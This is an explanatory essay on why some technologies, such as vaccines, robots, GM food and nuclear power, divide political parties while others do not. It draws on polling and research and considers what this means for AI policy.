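# Why new technologies divide political parties, and whether AI policy can avoid it

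## What does it mean for a technology to become politically polarised?

A technology becomes politically polarised when people's views of it come to depend on which party they support. In the United States this happened with Covid-19 vaccines and with many measures against climate change. Most risky inventions never divide the parties. Political scientists and psychologists have studied the process mainly through older cases such as nuclear power and gene-modified food. In the 2020s people began to ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) would also become polarised. Governments are now writing their first laws on it.

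Journalists and scholars use "polarised" to describe several different conditions. Sometimes they mean only that a technology is publicly controversial. Sometimes they mean issue polarisation, in which opinions on a question move apart towards opposite ends. They may also mean sorting, in which people's views line up with their party, even if the overall spread of views stays the same. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other side's supporters, as distinct from disagreement with their policies. These conditions often, but not always, occur together.

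### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 voters, 500 belong to a Blue party and 500 to an Orange party. Delivery drones and brain implants are each supported by exactly half the voters.

| | Blue voters | Orange voters | Whole public | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones | 250 for, 250 against | 250 for, 250 against | 50% for | 0 points |
| Brain implants | 400 for, 100 against | 100 for, 400 against | 50% for | 60 points |

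The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who hold a given view. The gap on drones is zero, so knowing how someone votes doesn't help in guessing their view, while a guess about implants based on party will be right four times in five.

The table doesn't show how strongly voters feel. Suppose they also place themselves on a seven-point scale, from 1 (ban it) to 7 (promote it everywhere). On drones, everybody chooses 1 or 7. On implants, everybody chooses 3 or 5. Drones then show as much issue polarisation as the scale allows, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 3, but no party division, because the average Blue voter and the average Orange voter are both at 4. Implants show less issue polarisation, with a standard deviation of 1, but there is party division, because the average is 4.6 for Blue voters and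 3.4 for Orange voters.

Politicians face different incentives in the two disputes. A Blue or Orange leader who publicly opposes drones offends half of her own voters, so both have reason to keep quiet. On implants, a leader who takes her party's majority view offends only one in five of her voters.

American history includes disputes similar to the one over drones. In *Once More Unto the Breach*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) notes that from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, the Democratic Party contained both the voters most opposed to further advances in civil rights and those most in favour, with Republicans in between. In the late 1960s, the Democrats also included both the protesters against the Vietnam War and the police and blue-collar workers who beat them.

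A country can move from the drone pattern to the implant pattern in two ways. Either 150 Blue opponents of the technology become supporters while 150 Orange supporters become opponents, or the same 300 people keep their opinions and change parties. In both cases the split becomes 80% against 20%, and national support stays at 50%. Both happen in practice. Fiorina cites studies of the 2016 election in which some voters chose a candidate and then adopted the candidate's positions. Abortion seems to be an exception, because people will change party to match their view on it. The average Republican and the average Democrat differed little on abortion until the early 1990s. The parties then diverged, although the national distribution of opinion had barely changed in decades.

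### How researchers measure division

The partisan gap is the easiest of these quantities to compute. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) take the share of Democrats who agree with a statement and subtract the share of Republicans who agree. The sign of the result shows which party agrees more. Dropping the sign gives the size of the gap, which researchers can average over many issues.

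The size of the gap between two parties can still mislead, because it doesn't show whether majorities of both hold the same view. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July 2026. In it, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed new data centres (the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run) in their area, so majorities of both parties agreed despite a 15-point gap. The survey also found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If those figures had been 61% and 39%, the gap would still have been 22 points, but a legislator would have faced a majority for this view in only one party.

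The result also depends on whom pollsters ask and what they ask. In a July 2026 poll by Politico and Public First, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*, 53% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed data centre development within three miles of their home, against 33% of Donald Trump's voters. That 20-point gap is close to Annenberg's, but here only a third of the Republican side objected. A month later, according to TechRadar (2026), a poll for Heatmap Pro found that 75% of registered voters opposed a facility near their community, and that Republican opponents outnumbered Republican supporters by 43 points. The difference between the polls may partly reflect a real change in opinion over the summer, but some of it surely comes from the wording, the distance named, and the difference between identifying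 as a Republican and having voted for Trump. Comparing Democrats with Republicans also leaves out many Americans, since fewer than 60% now identify with either party, by Fiorina's account.

Measuring issue polarisation requires looking at the whole distribution of opinion, because an average can hide how far apart people are. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) places 1.14 million people on common scales. Israelis and South Koreans have almost the same average position on social liberalism, but the standard deviation is 0.78 in Israel and 0.30 in South Korea. Polarisation can also mean that opinion clusters around two positions rather than one, or that people's views on one subject predict their views on another. The paper finds that these three measures rank countries almost independently of one another, so a claim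 that one country is "more polarised" than another means little unless it specifies the measure.

Researchers still dispute whether Americans have moved apart on the issues. Fiorina concludes that the parties sorted but the public did not polarise, because in half a century of surveys moderates remain the largest group and most answers fall near the middle of the scale. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*. They used 14 questions on social, economic and racial policy from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For each election, an algorithm split respondents into two groups so that people within each group were as alike as possible. The researchers then measured the distance between the groups' average positions on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 64%, from 0.22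 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with nearly all of the increase between 2008 and 2020. Voters switching to the party that suits them cannot explain this increase, because the calculation does not use party affiliation.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Fiorina objects to combined indexes because they rise when opinions become more consistent across subjects, even if no one becomes more extreme. The same objection seems to apply to measuring the distance between two clusters. Young and colleagues themselves note that restrictive views on abortion now go together with other right-leaning views, which was not generally so in 1988. For a new technology, this consistency may matter more than extremity, because it means each side already has a set of connected opinions when the technology arrives.

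The standard measure of affective polarisation is the "feeling thermometer". Interviewers ask people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers calculate the gap by subtracting each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average gap among Americans rose from 22.64 in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people rated the other party lower. Ratings of the opposing party fell further in the 2024 election study, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025).

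It is unclear how much hatred these numbers reflect. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, argues that a hostile answer has no consequences for the person giving it and may be little more than cheering for one's team. He cites a survey by Eitan Hersh in the north-eastern states, in which 19% of respondents would be upset if their child married a Democrat and 32% if their child married a Republican. When Hersh asked baseball fans the same question about supporters of a rival team, between 17% and 20% said they would be upset. Druckman and Levendusky showed that people rating the other party think about its politicians more than its voters, and that they dislike the politicians more. A low rating may also simply record disagreement over policy, in which case the thermometer does not isolate feeling.

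Iyengar and colleagues describe an experiment that is harder to explain away. Participants chose between two high-school students for a college scholarship. About 80% of partisans picked the student from their own party, and even when the other student had clearly better grades, they chose that student no more than 30% of the time. They were judging teenagers rather than party leaders, though they probably had little at stake in the choice. The thermometer is also limited for studying a single technology because it measures feelings about parties. If the two drone camps in the example came to loathe each other, the average ratings of Blue and Orange might not change.

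Researchers use voting records to measure division among legislators. They count how often most of one party votes against most of the other, or place members on a scale according to who votes with whom. These scales show how far apart members are, not how extreme their policies are. Voting records also cover only the bills that leaders allow to reach a vote, so a technology that both parties prefer to avoid barely appears in them. They are a poor guide to public opinion too, because officials' views match their party much more closely than voters' views do. For example, Fiorina finds that about a quarter of Republicans say abortion should always be a woman's own choice.

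### Attention, and divisions that do not follow party

A large gap in opinion has little political effect if nobody thinks about the subject. Salience is how much attention voters and media give to an issue, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people which issues matter most to them. A change in salience can make voters more or less divided overall even if their opinions on each issue stay the same. The formal model in *Comparing Electoral Polarization Levels* (2024) gives each voter a stance c on a matter where most people roughly agree and a stance d on a divisive one, with a weight α for the salience of the divisive matter. As a simple illustration, if a voter's overall position is c + αd, two voters who both have c = 0 but have d = 1 and d = −1 are 0.4 apart when α is 0.2 and 2 apart when α is 1.

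Parties have some control over that weight. Atkinson, in *The two faces of issue polarisation and their impact on party competition*, compared voters' preferences in six Western European countries with what the parties posted on Twitter during campaigns. Issues that sharply divided the public often divided the parties' supporters from one another much less, as with soft drugs and same-sex marriage. The parties posted less about issues on which voters held extreme views, and more about issues that set their own supporters against their rivals'. This fits the drone example, where staying silent is safer for a party.

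People may also divide over a technology for reasons unrelated to party. Port automation can set dockworkers against shipping firms, a wind farm can set nearby villages against the city that uses the power, and doctors may disagree with their patients about a diagnostic program. Each of these disputes can divide members of the same party. In the Annenberg survey, 70% of adults under 30 opposed local data centres, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over, a 13-point gap nearly as large as the one between the parties. On the broader question of how AI would affect the country, use of AI divided people more than age or party. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 54% expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of the heaviest users.

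Such social divisions can be small. Ibrahim and colleagues found that age, education, income and similar traits predict political attitudes only weakly, and in directions that vary from country to country. They also found that in 39 of 81 countries, people divide most over something a left-right scale would not capture, such as distrust of elites. The partisan gap is also harder to apply outside the United States, which is unusual in having just two large parties of similar size. A country with six parties has fifteen possible gaps, one for each pair of parties.

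### Why party division matters for policy

Where passing a law takes votes from both parties, a division between them can stop legislation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 got past a 57-day obstruction by southern Democrats because 27 Republican senators joined northern Democrats to end it. A cross-party coalition like this (an alliance on one issue between people who oppose each other on most others) needs supporters in both parties. If 80% of one party supports a measure but only 20% of the other does, the second party has few members who might join. Governments can sometimes act without the other party, by decree or with a bare majority, but their opponents then have a strong reason to undo the rule when they take office, so companies and regulators may end up planning around the next election.

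Still, not everyone regards party conflict over a technology as a failure. An essay in the science magazine Undark (2019) recalls an older view, running from Aristotle to Hannah Arendt, in which politics is how a community reaches a collective judgement about its values and the common good. Facts inform that judgement but cannot replace it. They cannot settle, for example, how much risk a town should bear for the benefit of a whole country. According to the MIT Press Reader's *Why Science Can't Settle Political Disputes*, when people expect science to answer such questions, each side becomes convinced that science is on its side. Nor is "politicising" always an accusation. Brown's *Politicizing Science* distinguishes critical uses of the word from purely descriptive ones and from those that express a view of democracy.

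There is also a practical argument for party division, which is that it gives voters a choice. When both parties split evenly, as they did over the drones, voters cannot settle the matter in a general election. Keeping a dispute out of party politics does not make it peaceful, either. By Fiorina's account, the conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam led to violence far more often than today's party conflicts do. The argument about choice is weaker when the disagreement is about a fact, such as whether a vaccine causes a disease, because an election can settle who makes vaccine policy but not whether the vaccine is safe.

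## Do economic upheavals caused by new technology redraw political divides?

One explanation of party division is that a new technology makes some people richer while others lose their work or standing. The losers look for a politician who will take their side, and either an existing party changes its programme to attract them or a new one forms. If this is right, anyone who can work out who will lose from a technology should be able to predict its politics.

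In the classic account, published in 1967, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan explained the party systems of Western Europe by "cleavages", lasting social divisions around which people form parties, unions and other organisations. The industrial revolution created two of these. Towns and manufacturers clashed with landowners and farmers, for example over grain tariffs, and owners clashed with workers. The conflict between owners and workers produced a socialist or labour party in nearly every country. Separate farmers' parties became established chiefly in Scandinavia, while elsewhere existing parties mostly took up rural interests. Party loyalties outlasted the disputes that created them, and Lipset and Rokkan observed that the parties of the 1960s still largely matched the social divisions of the 1920s.

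Socialist parties, however, fought over who should own the machines and who should get the proceeds, rather than campaigning to abolish the steam engine. A technology can therefore change who votes for whom without the parties disagreeing about the technology itself.

### Machine-breaking before workers could vote

English workers attacked machines long before they had a party of their own. The best known were the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1813. The government sent 12,000 troops against them, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in the Peninsular War in 1808 (Frey, Berger and Chen, *Political machinery*, 2018). Workers had reason to complain, because between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain grew by 46%, while real wages grew by only 14% and working hours rose by 20%.

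A larger wave of unrest came in 1830, when farm labourers attacked threshing machines. Threshing, the beating of grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let each worker thresh five times as much. Threatening letters went out in the name of an invented "Captain Swing". Age of Revolution's *Captain Swing and the last great rising of agricultural labourers* reproduces one that gave a Dover farmer until Monday to put his machine away or be hanged. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

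Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, bad harvests, poor relief and the enclosure of common land. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They searched newspaper advertisements and farm surveys for threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes where they found none and 26.1% where they found at least one.

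That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by how much of their soil was heavy clay. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes that were all clay had about half as many machines as parishes with none. Clay was unrelated to poor relief or to unrest before 1830. Yet parishes with more clay had fewer riots in 1830–32, which is hard to explain except by their having fewer machines.

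The resulting estimate of about 6.5 extra riots per machine is too high, because the advertisements used to count machines missed many of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements mentioned a machine in only 36 of these. If the advertisements missed machines at the same rate everywhere, the effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still more than twice the parish average of 0.3 riots.

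The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where enclosure had taken away the common land where labourers kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

In their 2017 working paper, Caprettini and Voth also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas the riots had hit. The abstract of the published article no longer includes this finding.

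The labourers had no party to turn to, and most of them could not vote until 1884. So the riots support the claim that a machine can leave people worse off and angry, but they cannot show how such people vote.

### How researchers measure exposure to robots

The robot industry's federation counts machines by country and industry, not by town, and nobody records which voters have lost jobs to robots. Researchers studying modern elections therefore use the jobs that people in a place already had to estimate how hard automation hit it.

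Frey and colleagues did this for 722 American commuting zones, the areas within which most people both live and work. They took each industry's share of local employment in 2011 and multiplied it by the national increase in robots per thousand workers in that industry between 2011 and 2015. They then added up the results for all 19 industries:

exposure of area j = Σᵢ (share of area j's jobs in industry i) × (national increase in robots per thousand workers in industry i)

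Suppose carmakers across the country add 10 robots per thousand workers and all other employers add 0.1. An area with 20% of its jobs in car plants scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.08, while an area with 2% scores about 0.3.

The formula assumes that a car plant in Ohio automates at the same pace as car plants generally. Researchers use this assumption instead of counting local robots because actual purchases depend on local conditions, such as a boom or a strong union, that may also affect votes. But car towns may have changed politically for reasons unrelated to robots. Researchers deal with this partly by controlling for other local traits, and partly by predicting robot adoption from the same industries abroad, since German carmakers' robot purchases presumably don't depend on politics in Michigan.

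Even a well-built measure of this kind only compares places with one another, so it would show no effect if robots had changed voting equally everywhere in the country. It also doesn't show who changed their vote, which might have been a welder who lost his job or a shopkeeper who lost the welder's business.

### Did robots elect Donald Trump?

Frey and colleagues compared exposure to robots with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties. Each additional unit of exposure was associated with a Republican gain of 2.0 points. This estimate fell to 1.0 when they controlled for unemployment, education, race and similar traits, and to 0.5 when they compared areas only within the same state and added controls for industry and Chinese imports. It was 1.3 when they predicted each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1980. When they also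 used European robot adoption in place of American, the most demanding version gave 6.8 with a standard error of 5.9, which is too imprecise to be informative.

They then used the 1.3-point estimate to calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had hardly grown after 2011. They rightly advise caution about this result. Trump won the three states by fewer than 78,000 votes in total, and Clinton wins Pennsylvania in the calculation by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With the results scaled down to the 0.5-point estimate, Clinton gains only Michigan and Trump still wins, so the evidence that robots decided the election is a good deal weaker than the evidence that they helped him.

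### Robots and the radical right in Europe

*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) applied a similar regional measure to 83 elections in 14 Western European countries. A one-standard-deviation rise in a region's exposure increased the radical right's vote share, which averaged 5.7%, by 1.8 percentage points.

They also built a measure for individuals. A worker who lost a car-plant job to a robot may now clean a restaurant, and his current job would not show that he had been vulnerable. So they used surveys from the early 1990s to estimate which occupations a person of a given age, sex, education and region would have held before the robots came. They weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it to get a vulnerability score, then multiplied that score by the growth in the country's robot stock over the two years before the election.

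A rise of one standard deviation in this measure made a person 2.8 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right. Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy, and they felt less able to influence politics.

In any one election, everyone in a country faces the same national pace of robot adoption, so differences in exposure come entirely from age, sex, education and region. Other reasons why less educated men vote for the radical right could therefore be mistaken for an effect of robots. When Anelli and colleagues controlled for social class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, the estimated effect fell by about a quarter. In the final version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), the result also holds after controlling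 for nativism and fear of losing status. According to Bocconi University, where all three work, people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th.

It is less clear that robots put many Europeans out of work. *Does robotization affect job quality?* found no significant effect of robot exposure on employment rates in European regions between 1995 and 2005. Both results can be true. In Germany, according to research that Anelli and colleagues cite, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots removed, but factories hired fewer new workers. A young man whom a car plant would once have hired may well feel a loss, even though he is not counted as having lost a job.

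### Why the losers blame trade and immigration

Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. He promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, many of which had been lost to machines, and he blamed foreign competition and immigrants for the losses. This doesn't fit the simplest account of how technology redraws political divides, in which voters hurt by robots want a party that opposes robots.

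Ignorance alone does not explain this, because many Americans already had a grievance about automation that a politician could have used. In a 2014 poll of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were not working, which Frey and colleagues cite, 35% named technology replacing jobs as one reason, slightly more than the 32% who named jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines.

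One reason is that voters cannot easily separate the causes of a factory's decline. Anelli and colleagues cite work by Di Tella and Rodrik in which people favoured trade protection even when job losses came from technology or falling demand. Automation may also provoke a more direct psychological reaction. In an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, participants asked to propose layoffs at a company chose more immigrant workers when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring.

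The remedies differ too. A government can impose a tariff or close a border, and the harm seems to fall on foreigners. Restricting robots would hurt domestic firms, often the most successful ones, and their remaining employees. Nationalist parties also promise general protection from trade, migration and distant elites, so voters don't need to decide which of these put them out of work.

Although workers at risk of automation want more redistribution, Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to automation reduced support for the pro-trade left and produced no significant gain for the protectionist left. They suggest that promises of compensation had lost credibility as government budgets tightened and the main parties' welfare policies converged. Automation also shrank the unions that had tied factory workers to the left.

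Robots therefore seem to have led some workers to switch parties without becoming a party issue themselves. In terms of the earlier example, the Orange party gains former Blue voters without either party having to take a position on the machine.

### Why many transitions left no party divide

Most technological change has had even less political effect. Over the twentieth century, machines replaced American railway telegraphers, telephone operators and dockers, with little lasting effect on the parties. Frey and colleagues attribute this to expanding manufacturing and improving education, which allowed most workers to move to better-paid jobs and raised the middle class's share of national income until the 1970s.

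The speed and concentration of job losses also seem to matter. Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing was the main winter work of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and that the machines created no skilled jobs, since horses, women and boys could run them. Telephone operators, by contrast, were a small part of the workforce, and their jobs disappeared gradually.

These conditions are sensible, but they make the theory harder to test. If researchers decide only afterwards that the losers were too few or had too many alternatives, the theory can explain any outcome. It makes a prediction only when they measure the alternatives in advance, for example by distance from a factory town. Even then, it predicts discontent better than it predicts which party will benefit.

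### When the exposed workers are graduates

AI can do much of the work of lawyers, programmers and analysts, who mostly benefited from earlier waves of computing. Graduates tend to hold liberal values and vote for mainstream or green parties. If insecurity pushes people to the radical right regardless of education, some graduates should move there too. If insecure graduates mainly want a stronger safety net, the left should gain.

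*Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) uses a survey conducted in 27 countries in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. About a third of respondents, both with and without degrees, thought a robot or software would likely replace them within five years. Graduates who thought so were about 3 percentage points more likely than other graduates to support a populist or radical-right party. They were about 2 points less likely to support a left-wing party, but that difference could be due to chance. The result did not depend on counting the US Republicans as populist.

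Knotz found two opposing tendencies behind these totals. Graduates who felt replaceable wanted more generous benefits, which drew them towards the left, but a stronger influence drew them away from it. He suspects this was a growth in authoritarian attitudes, which the survey did not measure. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already lean towards populist parties may be gloomier about their jobs.

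Among non-graduates, feeling replaceable made no significant difference to support for the populist right, which fits poorly with the standard account. However, Knotz found a marked effect among the least educated people with relatively high household incomes, which suggests that the threat of being replaced matters most to people with something to lose.

Graduates' fear of automation may also not match their actual risk very closely. *Automation, workers’ skills and job satisfaction* notes that educated people follow the public debate more, which could make them more afraid even if their jobs are safer, though they may also see the benefits better.

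A four-country survey, *What is Work For?* (2026), gives reason to doubt that graduates will react as a bloc. It grouped workers by what they want from a job, such as pay or a sense of community. The political differences between these groups were as large among white-collar and high-income workers as among manual and service workers. In Britain, older workers who valued community and feared that AI would replace them were more supportive of economic redistribution, a left-wing response rather than a radical-right one.

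Worried graduates would also need a party that wants to represent them as losers from AI. The radical right, which gained support from the spread of robots, has so far not taken on that role. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) found that radical-right members of parliament mostly present AI as an opportunity, much as mainstream conservatives do.

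## Why do some technologies divide the parties while similar ones do not?

Economic loss cannot fully explain why some technologies divide the parties, because some of the technologies Americans argue about most, such as vaccines, threaten hardly anyone's job. Danger doesn't explain it either. Medical X-rays expose people to radiation and power lines expose them to magnetic fields, yet neither has caused lasting conflict between Republicans and Democrats.

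Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance* that researchers have misunderstood polarised risks by studying only those risks. In a 2014 survey, 1,800 Americans rated various risks from none to extremely high. Kahan compared their answers with their place on a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. The correlation was −0.65 for global warming, −0.55 for private gun ownership and −0.50 for fracking. Squaring these correlations shows that between 25% and 42% of the variation in answers was associated with politics. The share was about 1% or less for mobile-phone radio waves, power lines, artificial sweeteners, food colourings, gene-modified food and nanotechnology.

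Kahan tests popular explanations against technologies that have not divided the parties. If scientific ignorance caused polarisation, Americans would be divided over X-rays, since half of them don't know that atoms are larger than electrons. If frightening stories caused it, they would be divided over nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularised the "grey goo" doomsday scenario, and environmental activists campaigned on the subject for more than a decade. Yet manufacturers put nanotechnology into about 2,000 consumer products without a public outcry, and over 75% of Americans say they know little or nothing about it.

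This shows that ignorance and alarming stories are not enough to divide the parties, although they might contribute when some other factor is present. Sweeteners and global warming differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify that factor, so it is more useful to compare technologies that closely resemble each other.

### Two vaccines against cancer

*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) examines the closest pair, the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV). Both infections spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV mainly in the cervix.

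The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991. State health boards then required it for school enrolment. Legislatures had long ago given the boards this power, so there was no legislative vote to fight over. By the mid-2000s, more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the vaccine.

The HPV vaccine Gardasil reached the market in 2006. Its manufacturer, Merck, wanted to establish it before GlaxoSmithKline could sell a rival, so it applied for fast-track approval, which regulators reserve for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, but only women get it, so the approval covered only women and girls. The CDC recommended vaccinating girls at 11 or 12, before they were likely to be sexually active, and magazines were soon writing about a "promiscuity" vaccine.

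Merck also funded a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine for school. It hired Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion, which alarmed religious conservatives. Merck also donated to the election campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with those conservatives. Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine. Journalists uncovered Merck's contributions, the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone had been vaccinated under it, and Merck stopped lobbying. Dozens of states considered a requirement, but only Virginia's legislature passed one, after Merck agreed to open a Gardasil factory there. By 2013 only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the course (Kahan 2013, *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*).

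Kahan and Landrum think the important difference was where parents first heard about each vaccine. Most learned of the hepatitis B vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen and trusted. The Cultural Cognition Project's *HPV Vaccine* describes how most learned of the HPV vaccine from cable news and other partisan outlets, which presented it as a fight between familiar political enemies. Religious groups had said they would not oppose the vaccine if states did not make it compulsory. Kahan and Landrum also cite laboratory experiments in which opinions on the HPV vaccine became more divided when experts appeared to split along cultural lines. Rhode Island required the HPV vaccine in 2015 through its health department, without a vote of the legislature.

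However, a comparison of two cases cannot show which difference mattered. The girls-only approval, the lobbying and the campaign for legislation all happened at the same time. The HPV vaccine also arrived 15 years after the hepatitis B vaccine, when the country was more partisan. Hepatitis B can pass from mother to baby, so doctors can recommend that vaccine without mentioning sex. Many Americans also distrusted drug companies like Merck. *How Did We Get Here* cites a 2007 poll in which about 70% agreed that such companies put profits ahead of people.

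Not all the resistance was partisan. In interviews collected in *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, American policymakers and paediatricians doubted that schools should require a vaccine against a virus that does not spread in classrooms. *The feminization of HPV* lists both New York and Texas among the states where bills failed. Schools required the hepatitis B vaccine, so its 90% uptake is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

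### How the quiet vaccine became partisan

Democrats now favour the hepatitis B vaccine more than Republicans do, too. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn* (2025), 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would be likely to recommend it for a newborn in their household. In a January 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were confident that the vaccine is safe for children.

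Days after Annenberg finished its survey, federal vaccine advisers voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby, according to CIDRAP's *CDC advisers drop decades-old universal hepatitis B birth dose recommendation*. Under the new advice, only babies whose mothers tested positive would routinely get one. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, had chosen these advisers after dismissing their predecessors. The CDC adopted the change on December 16, 2025, according to Scientific American's *CDC Formally Drops Guidance for Universal Hepatitis B Shots at Birth*, though legal challenges have since put it on hold. Politicians did not divide purely by party, as Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and liver doctor, called the vote "a mistake" (Fortune, 2025).

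The vote cannot have started the fall in vaccinations. In *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (2026), Masters, the lead researcher, says the decline began in mid-2023 and links it to general vaccine hesitancy. The share of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026 (Chatlani, *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply*, 2026).

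This history supports Kahan's view that no technology is partisan by nature. But it weakens the case for leaving decisions to expert boards, because such boards keep a subject out of politics only while politicians don't care who sits on them.

### Gene-modified food in America and Europe

Gene-modified (GM) crops allow a different comparison, because the technology is the same on both sides of the Atlantic. In a 2012 essay, Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, estimated that GM ingredients were in more than 70% of manufactured foods in the United States and about 5% in Europe. According to the essay, small European farmers first raised the alarm about crops supplied by their large multinational competitors. Environmental activists then made GM food part of their wider case against big business. This brief explanation omits other likely causes, such as the loss of trust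 in food regulators after the "mad cow" epidemic of the 1990s.

Europe's dispute over GM food also did not clearly follow party lines. In 2008, for example, a conservative French government suspended the growing of a GM maize. The dispute therefore shows that GM food can provoke intense public opposition, but it is weaker evidence that GM food can divide parties.

Conflict between organisations does not necessarily spread to voters. Mandel (2005), in *Technology Wars*, examined the literature of 28 US interest groups concerned with GM products and found that 23 listed only risks or only benefits, compared with six of 13 groups concerned with nuclear power. Yet in opinion surveys, the public was more divided over nuclear power than over GM products.

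In 2012 Californians voted on whether to require labels on GM food. The Cultural Cognition Project warned that the campaign for labels used language and characters likely to appeal to egalitarians and antagonise people who value hierarchy and individual freedom. The proposal failed on the same day that Barack Obama won the state by about 20 points, so many of his voters must have opposed it. Supporters of labelling spent $25 million in California, Washington and Oregon and lost in all three. Congress later passed a law blocking states from making their own labelling rules. Fewer than half of Americans knew that GM foods were on sale.

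American institutions may have helped keep the subject out of party politics. The New Atlantis argues that elected officials rarely oppose biotechnology because it is a major industry, so objections go to regulatory agencies, which consider only a narrow range of them. Before approving a GM salmon in 2015, the Food and Drug Administration received about 38,000 public comments and dismissed all but about 90 as not addressing its analysis. Some opponents therefore had nowhere to make their case, so the lack of party conflict does not mean that they changed their minds.

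### Nuclear power in France and the United States

France built most of its reactors from an American design, but its main parties long agreed on nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, a conservative government ordered dozens of reactors to reduce dependence on imported oil. The Communist Party also supported the programme, which created secure jobs in a state-owned company. Many citizens objected, and a protester died at a demonstration in 1977. The Socialists cancelled one planned plant after taking power in 1981 but kept building others. The parties' agreement weakened in 2012, when the Socialist François Hollande campaigned to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75% to 50%.

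One plausible reason nuclear power divided the parties less in France is that it offered the right national independence and the left state industry. In the United States, private companies owned most of the plants, and the environmental movement that opposed them had growing ties to the Democrats. But France's more centralised government also gave opponents fewer opportunities to block construction, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the vaccines.

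American leaders now largely agree. The Trump administration and members of Congress from both parties support expanding nuclear power, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Whether voters are converging depends on the question:

- In March 2026, 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, in Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). This 10-point gap was the smallest for any of six energy sources. It has probably narrowed, because the Democratic figure rose by 10 points from 2021 while Republican views changed only gradually.
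- In spring 2025, 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured building more plants. Pew found that support had risen by about the same amount in both parties since 2020, so the gap had hardly changed.
- In March 2026, 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear power, in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). That gap had grown from 10 points in 2022 to 16.
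- In March 2025, 74% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats favoured using nuclear energy at all, in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*. Republicans accounted for much of the recent rise.

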